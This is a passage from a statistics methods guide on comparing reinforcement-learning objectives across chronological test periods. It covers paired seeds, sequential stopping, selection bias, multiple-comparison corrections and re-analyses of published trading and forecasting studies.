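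Across the three goals, the correlation between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for measures of output and wealth inequality. When the government pursued both goals, basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, a 0-to-1 measure of inequality, by 0.039. With paired seeds, the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052, while treating the same runs as unpaired gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. For output per person, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one.

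Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few tax systems the government settles on, and that adding basic income only adjusts that system. Runs with the same seed did end with much closer output than runs with different seeds. But the two arms had the same learning objective and differed in only one policy option. When the objectives differ, the two models can diverge from the first update, and the benefit of sharing seeds may be as small as it was in *Memory or a Clock?*.

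Hardware can also remove the benefit of pairing runs by seed. Sharma notes that pairing helps less when the seed doesn't control the main sources of randomness. Lin and colleagues' trading agents are an extreme case, because their returns varied enormously even between repeats of one seed. A researcher can check for this by running several seeds twice with the same objective. If repeats of the same seed have a correlation of 0.3 in each arm, and the remaining noise is independent, the correlation between the arms can't exceed 0.3.

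Sharma's claim that pairing loses nothing when the correlation is zero holds for the variance, but not for a confidence interval from a few seeds on one split. Five pairs leave four degrees of freedom and a *t* multiplier of 2.78, while two separate groups of five leave eight and a multiplier of 2.31. The paired interval is therefore typically narrower only when the correlation exceeds about 0.3. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than using separate seeds.

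This drawback does not arise with one run per arm on each split, because the analysis already pairs the scores by period. The researcher may as well use the same seed for both arms within a split, and a new seed for each split. Any benefit will then appear in the differences, and the interval needs no adjustment.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

When the gap is large, a researcher can save computing by training a few seeds, testing the difference and adding more seeds only if the answer is unclear. But if the researcher stops as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate is no longer 5%.

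If the two objectives are equally good, a researcher who stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 has another chance of a false positive at each check. With five equally spaced checks and a normal approximation, the overall probability of a false positive is about 14%. With ten it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of checks, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05. Early stopping also exaggerates real differences, because it is most likely to happen when the observed difference is larger than the true one.

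The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. Another is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter p-value threshold at each one. For five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% under a normal approximation.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) developed *AdaStop* to decide, after each small batch of runs, whether a reinforcement-learning comparison needs more. The researcher chooses the batch size and the maximum number of batches in advance. After each batch, the program compares the observed difference with the differences that arise when it shuffles the algorithm labels among the runs. It sets the threshold for each check to keep the chance of a false positive over all the checks within a chosen limit. The comparison stops when the difference crosses the threshold or the maximum number of batches is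 reached. Otherwise, the researcher trains another batch. The method can also compare several algorithms while limiting the chance of any false positive among the comparisons.

*AdaStop* determines how many training runs to add, so its result on a fixed set of chronological splits supports a claim about those periods but not about similar ones. Repeated checks are also a problem when new periods become available. A firm that retests its two objectives every year, using a threshold of 0.05 each time, will find false differences too often.

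Researchers can usually recalculate the sample size after a first batch of runs with very little effect on the false-positive rate, as long as they use only the spread within each arm and don't look at the gap between the arms.

### Choosing a design

The table below lists the smallest designs with at least 80% power at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed scores and independent splits. For the claim about tested periods, the researcher can spread the runs evenly over the periods, and gaps are in seed standard deviations. For the claim about similar periods, gaps are in standard deviations of the paired difference. If the budget is too small for the relevant row, the confidence interval is still worth reporting.

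| Claim | True gap to detect | What to add | Design | Total training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These trained models differ | Any | Test items | Existing models | 0 |
| The objectives differ on the tested periods | 2 | Seeds | 6 runs per arm | 12 |
| The objectives differ on the tested periods | 1 | Seeds | 17 runs per arm | 34 |
| The objectives differ on the tested periods | 0.5 | Seeds | 64 runs per arm | 128 |
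| The objectives differ on similar periods | 1.7 | Nothing beyond the basic design | 5 splits, 1 run per arm on each | 10 |
| The objectives differ on similar periods | 1 | Splits | 10 splits, 1 run per arm on each | 20 |
| The objectives differ on similar periods | 0.5 | Splits | 34 splits, 1 run per arm on each | 68 |
| The objectives differ on similar periods, but only 5 splits exist | Less than 1.7 | Seeds, with a limited benefit | 5 splits, up to about 5 runs per arm on each; power may stay below 80% | Up to 50 |
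| The objectives will differ in future | Any | New periods as they occur | Both objectives fixed now and tested later | Depends on the gap |

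## Tuning, selection and testing many objectives

The intervals and sample sizes above are correct for one comparison that the researcher planned before seeing any scores. In practice, a researcher may keep the best of several seeds, use the most favourable checkpoint, try a dozen learning rates, move the split dates, or report whichever metric or objective did best. If test scores influence any of these choices, the reported gap includes the luck that made one option look best, and the usual interval does not account for it.

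### What the best of five runs gains by luck

Suppose objectives A and B are equally good, but on each split the researcher trains B once, trains A with five seeds and reports A's best test score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With the seed standard deviation of 1.5 from the invented example, A would lead by an average of 1.7 points, more than half of its 3.0-point lead in that example.

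| Runs to choose from | Average gain, in seed standard deviations | Gain in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |

The gain favours A on every split, so averaging over splits doesn't remove it, and the interval doesn't widen to reflect it. With the variances used earlier, a 95% interval from five splits would wrongly show A ahead about 24% of the time.

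Reporting the best of five for both objectives cancels the bias only if they have the same seed variance. Otherwise, the noisier objective gains more.

### Checkpoints, settings and metrics

The choice of checkpoint can decide which arm wins. Lin and colleagues compared the standard PPO update with a version restricted to the fifteen stocks actually traded, starting both arms from the same eight trained networks. With checkpoints chosen on validation data, the median test return was 430% for the modified update and 178% for the standard one. With the final weights, it was 168% for the modified update and 272% for the standard one. A researcher who chose the checkpoint rule after seeing these returns could have named either update the winner. Lin and colleagues reported both rules and concluded that the test returns were too noisy to show which update was better.

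Settings chosen on test data are just as unreliable. The rule of buying recent winners beat buy-and-hold by 68 percentage points in the test period when it ranked stocks by the past 60 days. Ranking them by the past 20 days would have raised that lead to 424 points, but the 20-day version had trailed buy-and-hold by 6 points in 2024 and by 19 in 2022.

Choosing between metrics or split dates can also favor a lucky result. Choosing between two similar metrics adds less bias than choosing between two independent experiments, because similar metrics usually agree, but it still adds some.

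### Tuning one arm more than the other

Tuning on validation data avoids selecting on test scores, but the comparison is still biased if one objective receives more tuning than the other. Suppose a researcher tries 20 learning rates for objective A and leaves B at its default. Even if every final run uses a new seed and untouched test data, A's lead may come from a better learning rate. Running more seeds would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of objective and tuning, but wouldn't separate the two.

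Giving both arms the same number of trials is a reasonable rule, but the older objective often still starts with an advantage because the default settings come from earlier work with it.

A different bias arises if the researcher keeps a trained model instead of its settings. A model that scores well on validation data partly because its training run was lucky may also score better on the test. If validation and test scores have a correlation of *r* across seeds, the model with the best validation score out of five is expected to score about 1.16 × *r* standard deviations above the mean on the test. Lin and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.25 for their standard settings, which would add about 0.4 points in the invented example. Someone who plans to use that model benefits from the gain, but it distorts a comparison of objectives if only A had five attempts.

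Unequal tuning does not always undermine a result. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for two of the models compared with the LSTM, but only the default for the LSTM. One of those two models, a network without memory that receives the current time step, came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Its best learning rate was the default, so tuning had not helped it. The LSTM might have done better with another rate, though, so its lead could be understated.

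### A tuning sweep with an unchanged control

Lin and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), changing one at a time. They trained each variant with five seeds and scored it by its average return above the market over the validation years 2022 to 2024. They had fixed the rule for choosing a winner in advance. Tripling the learning rate won, beating the original settings by 13.4 percentage points.

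They also reran the original settings with five more seeds, as if they were another variant. These runs scored 8.2 points higher than the first five, a difference that only chance can explain. The first five runs may have been unlucky, which would make every variant look better by comparison. The winning variant did not differ significantly from the unchanged rerun (p = 0.69), though each had only five runs.

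Lin and colleagues then trained 100 models with the higher learning rate. Their median validation result was 13.3%, compared with 6.0% for 100 models with the original settings, so the tuning did improve validation results. On the test period, 35 of the new models beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 of the originals (p = 0.36). The 95% interval for this six-point difference is about −7 to +19 points, so 200 models were too few to establish whether the tuning helped on the test period.

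A researcher can add the same control to any sweep:

1. Put one or more copies of the unchanged settings on the list of variants, with new seeds.
2. Treat the copies exactly like the other variants, with the same number of runs and the same checkpoint rule.
3. Compare the winner's lead over the baseline with the leads of the copies.
4. Train the winner and the unchanged settings again with fresh seeds, and estimate the improvement from these new runs alone.

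One copy gives only a rough idea of the noise. If ten variants are equally good, the highest of their five-run averages will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations of a five-run average above their common mean. A single copy isn't picked for its high score, so the winner can easily beat it by luck. Several copies make step 3 more informative, but step 4 matters most because it removes the luck that helped the winner get selected.

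### Measuring noise first and reseeding the winner

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an automated research system with these checks built in. A language model repeatedly edits the settings of a training program, running it once after each edit and reading the score. The networks learn to steer a simulated spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. This is not reinforcement learning, but selection causes the same problem.

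The system credits an improvement only after an audit:

1. It trains a fixed baseline with several seeds (ten in the reported experiments) and measures the standard deviation.
2. It takes the best few configurations from the search and trains each again with seeds that the search has not used.
3. It reports the average of the new runs instead of the score that won the search.
4. It accepts the result if that average beats the baseline's by at least two of the baseline's standard deviations and every new run meets the safety requirement.

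In one task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds (standard deviation 0.24). A wider network averaged 0.38 (standard deviation 0.07), so the audit selected the wider network. The baseline averaged 8.45, so luck could not explain the overall improvement, but it had determined which configuration looked best from single runs.

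The audit then returns each changed setting to its default to see which changes mattered. In another task, four changes seemed to have no effect when reversed one at a time, but reversing all four nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so the system kept them.

The two-standard-deviation rule is strict with ten runs on each side. A gap of that size is about 4.5 standard errors, so the rule would reject many smaller but real improvements. However, the system discards a new run if its training loss is more than twice the original run's. Jain and Linares intended this to catch hardware problems, but it could also hide runs that failed because of an unlucky seed.

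Jain and Linares also compared the language model with random search, which reached an error of 0.635 metres in the second task. They call the comparison suggestive and acknowledge that part of the gap arises because the random search did not cover training budgets as large as the one the language model chose.

### Correcting for many comparisons

New seeds remove luck in training, but the test periods stay the same. If a researcher tests 20 objectives on them and none is truly better, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. Three common corrections suit different situations:

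| Method | Error it limits | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|
| Holm's correction | Any false positive among a planned set of comparisons | The number of comparisons and a valid p-value for each |
| White's Reality Check | Declaring the best strategy better than a benchmark when none is | The returns of every strategy tried, on the same dates |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Mistaking the luckiest of many worthless strategies for a good one | The number of trials, the variance of their Sharpe ratios and the winner's returns |

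#### Holm's correction

Holm's method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four new objectives, each compared with B, have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The smallest is below 0.0125 and passes. The next is above 0.0167, so the method stops and only one objective counts as better, although three p-values are below 0.05. The method is valid even when the comparisons are related, such as when all four use the same runs of B.

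With few splits, correcting for the number of objectives tested substantially raises the lead needed for significance. In the invented example, a single planned comparison needs an average lead of 3.3 points. If A were chosen as the best of four objectives, it would need 5.1 points with the same spread.

A correction for multiple tests should count comparisons that the researcher planned but never ran. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and ran two. The LSTM's lead of 3.3 points had a p-value of 0.021, which Holm's method raised to 0.041 with the missing test included. The result was significant, but the plan also required a lead of at least 15 points, so Reveron-Fonseca reported the claim of a large memory advantage as unsupported.

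#### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a test for the best of many models on one historical record. For trading strategies it works like this:

1. Subtract the benchmark's return from each strategy's return on every day, and average the differences. The largest average is the observed result.
2. Resample blocks of days, using the same days for every strategy.
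3. In each resample, subtract each strategy's original average from its new one. This shows how the averages would vary if no strategy had a true advantage. Record the largest value.
4. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest value is at least as large as the observed result.

Near-duplicate strategies perform almost identically in each resample, so adding a copy hardly changes the p-value, whereas Holm's method would count the copy as a full extra comparison.

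The test needs the returns of every strategy tried, including those that other researchers tried on the same data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White addressed this in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* by expanding an earlier study's 26 trading rules into a much larger set and testing them together on 100 years of the Dow Jones index. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) summarises two later methods. Hansen's has more power than the original test, and Romano and Wolf's identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark instead of only the best.

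Like a Diebold-Mariano test, the Reality Check doesn't allow for training the models again with new seeds.

#### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio not with zero but with the ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies would reach on average:

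*S*₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. With five trials, the bracketed term is 1.19, close to the exact value of 1.16 for the best of five runs.

The winner's ratio *S* over *T* days then gives

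*z* = (*S* − *S*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − skewness × *S* + (kurtosis − 1) × *S*²/4)

Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, so a value of 0.95 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives an example with 545 recorded trials and 139 test days. The threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, far above the ratio of any strategy in the study. With 1,620 trials and the same number of days, the formula gives 0.29. Tripling the number of trials raises the threshold only slightly because the expected maximum grows slowly, and most of the penalty comes from the early trials.

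The formula treats trials as independent, but many are variations on one idea. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models search for trading strategies and found that about a hundred trials contained only six to eight independent return series. The bracketed term in the formula is 1.39 for seven trials and 2.53 for a hundred. For this reason, *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the effective number of independent trials.

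Researchers can exploit that adjustment if they keep searching while the threshold changes. Near-duplicate trials lower the effective number of trials. Mediocre trials also reduce *V*, and Gençay proves that adding an average trial lowers the threshold even when *N* is the full count. The remedies are to set a minimum for *V* in advance or never to let the threshold fall.

In Gençay's experiments, all 16 searches without the correction returned a strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with it returned none. On later data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero, so there was no clear sign that the correction had rejected a good strategy.

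Deflating the Sharpe ratio does not detect leaked information. The earlier *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) included a strategy that was deliberately given future prices, and the strategy's Sharpe ratio of 35 easily passed the deflation test.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Suppose a paper reports one objective with a p-value of 0.03. The result is significant at the 0.05 level if the researcher tried only that objective, but not if it was the best of five, because Holm's method then requires a p-value of 0.01 or less. The published scores can be identical in both cases, so a reader cannot determine from them which case applies.

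Bailey, Borwein and colleagues cite a limit of 45 variations for five years of daily data, and note that investment researchers typically don't report how many they tried. Such a limit could come from the formula above, which gives an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 for the best of 45 worthless strategies over five years.

Even a complete count may not be enough. *VST* (2026) reports the top 20 of 852 portfolios but could not calculate a full deflated Sharpe ratio, because its records contained each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not its returns. Saving daily returns for every run takes very little effort and allows any of these corrections later.

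Firms that continually test new ideas need to add each one to a running record. In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) give every new trading rule a share of a fixed error budget. Only returns after a rule's registration count as evidence, and a changed rule counts as a new one that needs its own share. They simulated 3,000 histories in which none of 24 rules had an edge. Repeated tests without a correction produced at least one false success in 94.5% of these histories, while their method produced none. However, the method is slow to detect an edge. A rule with a simulated edge of about 14% a year before costs passed 70% of the time, typically after more than nine years of trading days.

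### Fixing the plan before training

A researcher who specifies one comparison in advance needs no correction for multiple attempts. For the five-split experiment, the plan could be:

1. Write down the main metric, the split dates, the checkpoint rule, the seeds, the smallest gap that matters and the test or interval. List every objective, and choose a correction if there are several.
2. Give both arms the same tuning budget, with the same number of trials and seeds and equally wide ranges. Include an unchanged control.
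3. Tune only on data from before the test periods, then freeze the settings.
4. Train the final models with new seeds and score each test period once.
5. Keep a record of every run, including failures and abandoned ideas.
6. Leave the most recent period unopened until everything else is finished.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong in walk-forward testing because the validation data for split 5 may include the test years of splits 1 to 4. If the researcher tunes on those data and applies the settings to every split, the settings for the earlier splits will have been chosen using their own test data. It is safer to tune once on data from before the first test year, or separately within each split.

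The plan needs a date that others can check. Gençay put the protocol under version control before any run, used automated tests to confirm that the code matched it, and dated each later change. Reveron-Fonseca's software blocked access to the final set of maps until the analysis was fixed, then prevented them from being reopened with a different analysis.

Researchers can still explore, as long as they test what they find on new data. Lin and colleagues noticed in eight pairs of models that pairs with more similar holdings had more similar returns, with a rank correlation of −0.905 between shared holdings and the difference in returns. They registered a prediction and trained six new pairs to test it. The correlation among these was −0.771, which was in the predicted direction but weaker and not significant (p = 0.10). They left the original eight pairs out of the test because those pairs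 had suggested the idea.

A held-out final period is a useful check on selection, but it adds only one observation. If the sixth period resembles the first five and the differences are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for its paired difference, calculated from the invented data, is −5.1 to 11.1 points. Neither a narrow loss nor a win for A in that period would therefore settle whether its earlier lead was real. The researcher should report the result either way. Once the result has influenced any further choice, the period is no longer an untouched test.

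## Checking a published comparison and wording the result

A reader can check many published comparisons with a spreadsheet, as long as the paper gives results for each test period. This order of work suits most of them:

1. Rebuild the table of paired differences. Give each test period one row, and subtract one arm's average score from the other's. Ignore counts of wins and average ranks.
2. Count the independent periods, then the training runs per arm in each. Extra metrics, test questions or answers from the same model add to neither count.
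3. Find out what each error bar varies over, which may be test items, seeds or periods.
4. Decide which of the four types of claim the paper makes, and compute the interval for that claim.
5. Leave out each period in turn and recompute the average. The result is fragile if one period decides which arm wins.
6. Look for selection. Count the objectives, settings and metrics, and check whether both arms had the same tuning.

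### Ninety comparisons from six windows

*GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to redesign the inputs and reward of a PPO trading agent. The language model adds inputs such as momentum and volatility, and reward terms that penalise behaviour such as large losses or frequent trading. The baseline is PPO with raw prices and volumes as inputs and the return after costs as its reward. Both agents divide their money between five US stocks and cash. The experiment has six half-year windows from December 2020 to December 2023. In each window, the agent trains on the first half and is scored on its trading in the second, so each score covers about three months.

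Wu and colleagues checked the effect of the seed by running both versions with three seeds in every window and comparing them on five metrics. GIFT won 65 of the 90 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, a split this uneven would have a p-value of 0.00003.

These comparisons are far from independent. All five metrics come from the same daily returns, so a run that avoids one bad week will probably do better on most of them. The runs from the three seeds also trade the same stocks on the same days. Counting wins also leaves out the size of each gap. In the second window, GIFT's averages were better on all five metrics, but its return was only 0.14 percentage points higher.

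The published averages are enough to rebuild the table by window:

| Window | Return, GIFT | Return, baseline | Return gap (points) | Sharpe ratio gap | GIFT wins out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47% | −3.78% | +4.25 | +0.55 | 14 |
| 2 | 13.32% | 13.18% | +0.14 | +0.08 | 11 |
| 3 | −16.48% | −25.71% | +9.23 | +0.33 | 10 |
| 4 | −17.24% | −22.27% | +5.03 | +0.52 | 13 |
| 5 | 21.77% | 20.07% | +1.70 | +0.14 | 10 |
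| 6 | 7.58% | 8.59% | −1.01 | −0.01 | 7 |

GIFT had the higher return in five of the six windows, but six fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The return gap averages 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 7.2. The Sharpe gap averages 0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51.

The confidence interval for the Sharpe gap only just excludes zero. A sign-flip test on the same six gaps gives a p-value of 0.0625, and a correlation of 0.2 between windows would widen the interval to between −0.12 and 0.65. Leaving out any one of windows 1, 3, 4 and 5 also brings zero into the interval, partly because five windows give a less precise estimate than six. The evidence favours GIFT, but much less strongly than 65 wins out of 90 suggests.

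The paper's main results cover six portfolios, with one value for each in every window, and GIFT won 160 of 180 comparisons. The portfolios share dates and some stocks, so the window is again the unit of analysis. Averaged over the portfolios, the return gaps in the six windows are −0.1, 2.2, 6.2, 5.4, 2.9 and 1.3 points. Their mean is 3.0 (interval 0.4 to 5.5), which is fairly good evidence of a higher return if the windows are independent. The first gap is negative because GIFT earned 24% on energy stocks while the baseline earned 40%, yet GIFT has four wins and one loss on that portfolio in the count.

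The test with three seeds also suggests that luck inflated part of the main result. Its results are captioned as the technology portfolio's, but they closely resemble the returns of a mixed portfolio of Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson. GIFT led on that portfolio by an average of 7.5 points in the main comparison, but by only 3.2 points with three seeds.

Neither comparison isolates the learning objective, because GIFT changes the inputs and the reward together. Another experiment, on the mixed portfolio, isolates it by removing the extra reward terms but keeping the extra inputs. Like the invented example, it gives one result per objective in each window. With the extra reward terms, the return was higher by 6.2 and 12.4 points in windows 1 and 4, and lower by 0.6, 0.1, 8.7 and 5.9 points in the others. The average difference is +0.6 points, with an interval from −7.6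 to 8.7. Without window 4, the average would be −1.8, so which reward looks better depends on a single window.

The extra reward terms mainly target risk, and the largest fall from a peak was smaller with them in five of the six windows. The average reduction was 3.1 points, but its interval, from −1.6 to 7.7, also includes zero.

### Three readings of one standard deviation

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed how training combines individual rewards without changing the rewards themselves, for example by replacing their sum with their maximum, minimum or Sharpe ratio. One experiment trained PPO agents to divide money between eleven sectors of the US stock market. It compared training directly on the Sharpe ratio with two earlier methods that turn the ratio into a reward for each step.

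The design has ten test years, from 2012 to 2021, and five seeds per method in each year, for a total of 50 runs per method. Each agent trained on five years of data, followed by one evaluation year and then the test year. Unlike one run per split, this design can separate training luck from real changes between years. The ten years are not fully independent, because neighbouring training windows share four of their five years.

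Tang and colleagues plot each method's average Sharpe ratio by year, with a shaded band of one standard deviation across the five seeds. A 95% interval for the year's average would be about 1.24 times as wide (2.78/√5). Neither accounts for differences between years.

Over the whole experiment, the new method had a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92 and the better of the two earlier methods had 0.48 ± 0.79. The caption describes the second figure as the standard deviation across five seeds, but there are 50 runs behind each average. The interval for the gap of 0.64 depends heavily on what the ± sign covers:

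| If the standard deviation is across | Results per method | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds, each averaged over the years | 5 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| Ten years, each averaged over the seeds | 10 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| All runs, treated as independent | 50 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and it is the least defensible because five runs tested on the same year share that year's market. None of the three intervals pairs the results by year, which could make the interval much narrower. To get the right interval for similar years, a reader can read each method's ten yearly averages off the plot, subtract them year by year, and take the mean difference plus or minus 2.26 standard errors.

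Tang and colleagues also describe their method as the best or "highly competitive" in eight of the ten years. Readers still need the gap between methods for each year, since the method may have lost in a "highly competitive" year. Tang and colleagues tuned several PPO settings for this experiment, so readers should also check whether the earlier methods received the same tuning.

### Three seeds on one test period

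Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *F²Agent*, tested a trading system that combines prices, technical indicators, news and market sentiment. The system learns from labelled price movements instead of rewards, but a reader can check its statistics in the same way. The main test period runs from April to September 2025. For Apple shares and Bitcoin, Liu and colleagues trained the system and two simpler models with three seeds each, then ran paired *t*-tests on the annualised returns. Against a standard Transformer network, the system's lead in percentage points was:

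| | Apple | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Seed 43 | 24.8 | 11.2 |
| Seed 44 | 17.7 | 26.2 |
| Average | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| 95% interval, paired by seed (published) | 9.3 to 30.4 | −0.8 to 43.9 |
| 95% interval, unpaired (recalculated) | 4 to 36 | 10 to 33 |

These intervals cover new seeds for the same asset in the same six months, not other periods.

The pairing is also questionable, because the two networks have different structures and sharing seed 42 gives them little in common. On Bitcoin, the seeds that did well for one network happened to do badly for the other, which widened the paired interval. The published result just misses significance (p = 0.054), but an unpaired test would have shown a clear difference. With three seeds, neither test is very reliable. The smallest of the four published p-values, 0.015, is also above Holm's threshold of 0.0125. Liu and colleagues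 reasonably present the tests as supporting evidence rather than proof.

They also extended the test to March 20, 2026 for four assets, without changing the training data. The longer test contains the original one, so the two are not independent, but dividing the cumulative returns isolates the later months as a second period. On Apple, the system had gained 25.04% by the end of September and 28.93% by March. Since 1.2893/1.2504 is 1.031, it gained 3.1% in between, while the Transformer lost 8.1%. This assumes that the same trained models produced both results.

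In those later months the system led by about 11 points on Apple, 25 on Google and 13 on Bitcoin, but trailed by 18 on Tesla. Tesla had been its largest lead over the Transformer in the first period, at 35 points. The second period therefore supports the system on three assets and shows that a large lead can reverse from one period to the next. It has one run per model, and all four assets cover the same months.

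### Seven answers from one trained model

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues compared four algorithms for training a language model to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Modified GRPO leaves out the division. ReMax subtracts a learned baseline from the reward, and DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first three used the Brier score as the reward.

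Training followed the order of events, and all 1,265 test questions have forecast dates after the last training question was resolved. The study therefore has one chronological split. It reports one training run for each combination of algorithm and training data. The "7-run ensemble" in the results combines seven answers sampled from one trained ReMax model, so it still reflects a single training run.

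All the intervals and tests are based on variation across questions. The ReMax ensemble had a Brier score of 0.190 and OpenAI's o1 had 0.202, where lower is better, and the difference is significant. This supports a claim about those two models on similar questions. Modified GRPO scored 0.192, and its difference from o1 is not significant. These results do not show that ReMax is the better algorithm, because the two trained models differ by only 0.002 and the published table of tests does not compare them with each other. ReMax also had twice the learning rate, so even a clear gap could not be attributed to the algorithm alone.

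Forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of forecasting agents, allows for this by resampling whole events in its bootstrap. Its main test set has 797 forecasts about 230 events. In its comparison of GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation, removing the division significantly improved the probabilities and left the share of correct top answers about the same. The bootstrap intervals still leave out the variation between training runs.

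The two studies together provide some of the missing repetition. Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts too extreme under both rewards they tested. In the earlier study, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of standard GRPO's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the modified version. Three comparisons would agree in direction a quarter of the time by chance, so the agreement alone is weak evidence. But the gap in the earlier study is large, and Ye and colleagues derive mathematically how the division can shift the probabilities that training favours. These are better evidence for an effect of the algorithm than a narrow interval over questions from one pair of models.

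### Wording the five-split result

The invented example can support three statements of increasing strength. Each needs an assumption that the one before it does not:

| Claim | Wording | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| These trained models | "We trained one model per objective for each of five test periods. The models trained with A scored higher in four periods, by an average of 3.0 points over all five." | The scores are correct, and rescoring the models would not change them. |
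| These five periods | "Over these five periods, we estimate that A raises the average score by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2, with training noise measured from repeated runs on split 2)." | Training noise on split 2 is typical of the other splits and roughly follows a bell curve. |
| Similar periods | "For periods like these, we estimate an average advantage of 3.0 points for A (95% interval −0.3 to 6.3). The data do not settle whether A is better." | The five periods behave like independent draws from a stable collection, and the differences roughly follow a bell curve. |

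The third statement should also give the interval of −1.9 to 7.9, which allows for a correlation of 0.2 between the periods.

An overclaim from the same data might read: "Objective A consistently outperforms objective B and is robust across market regimes, winning 80% of tests." Five fair coin tosses split four to one or more unevenly 38% of the time, so "consistently" has little support. "Robust" implies that A's advantage holds in different kinds of market, but the experiment did not select periods by market type, and A lost one of the five. The 80% figure also leaves out that there were only five tests. A corrected version is: "Objective A scored higher in four of five test periods, by 3.0 points on average across all five (95% interval for similar periods −0.3 to 6.3). With one run per objective in each period, we cannot tell whether A's loss in the third period was due to the market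 or to training luck."

### No difference shown, or shown to be no different

When an interval includes zero, the study has not shown a difference. Authors often go further and write that the two objectives "perform equally well". To support that claim, a researcher has to name the smallest difference that matters and show that the true difference is smaller. That margin should depend on practical considerations such as the effort of switching to a new objective.

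Suppose the margin is 2 points. To show equivalence, the data must rule out a lead of 2 points or more for either A or B. Testing each possibility at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end.

| 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.6 | The objectives are equivalent for practical purposes. |
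| 0.3 to 1.5 | A is better, but by too little to matter. |
| 2.4 to 6.0 | A is better by enough to matter. |
| −5.8 to 7.0 | The study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. |

The last row is the 90% interval for the extra reward terms in GIFT. The data are compatible with a large advantage for either reward, so the average gap of 0.6 points does not show that the two perform equally well.

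The invented example is also inconclusive. Its 95% interval includes zero, and its 90% interval, 0.5 to 5.5, extends well beyond 2.

Showing equivalence often takes more data than researchers expect. If the two objectives were truly equal and the paired differences had a variance of 7, a study would need about 17 independent splits for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. A study with five splits and the same variance could not show it, because its 90% interval would be 5.0 points wide, which is wider than the 4-point range from −2 to +2.

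### A reporting checklist

A report of a chronological comparison should include:

- the claim, the confidence level and the smallest difference that matters, with the date when the researcher fixed them
- the dates of every training, validation and test period, and any overlap between them
- the number of training runs per objective in each period, and what changed from one run to the next
- every score by period and seed, including failed runs
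- the average paired difference with its interval, and whether the interval varies over items, runs or periods
- the average with each period left out in turn
- the number of objectives, settings and metrics tried, the tuning each arm received and the rule for choosing checkpoints
- the assumed dependence between periods, and the kinds of period that the data do not include
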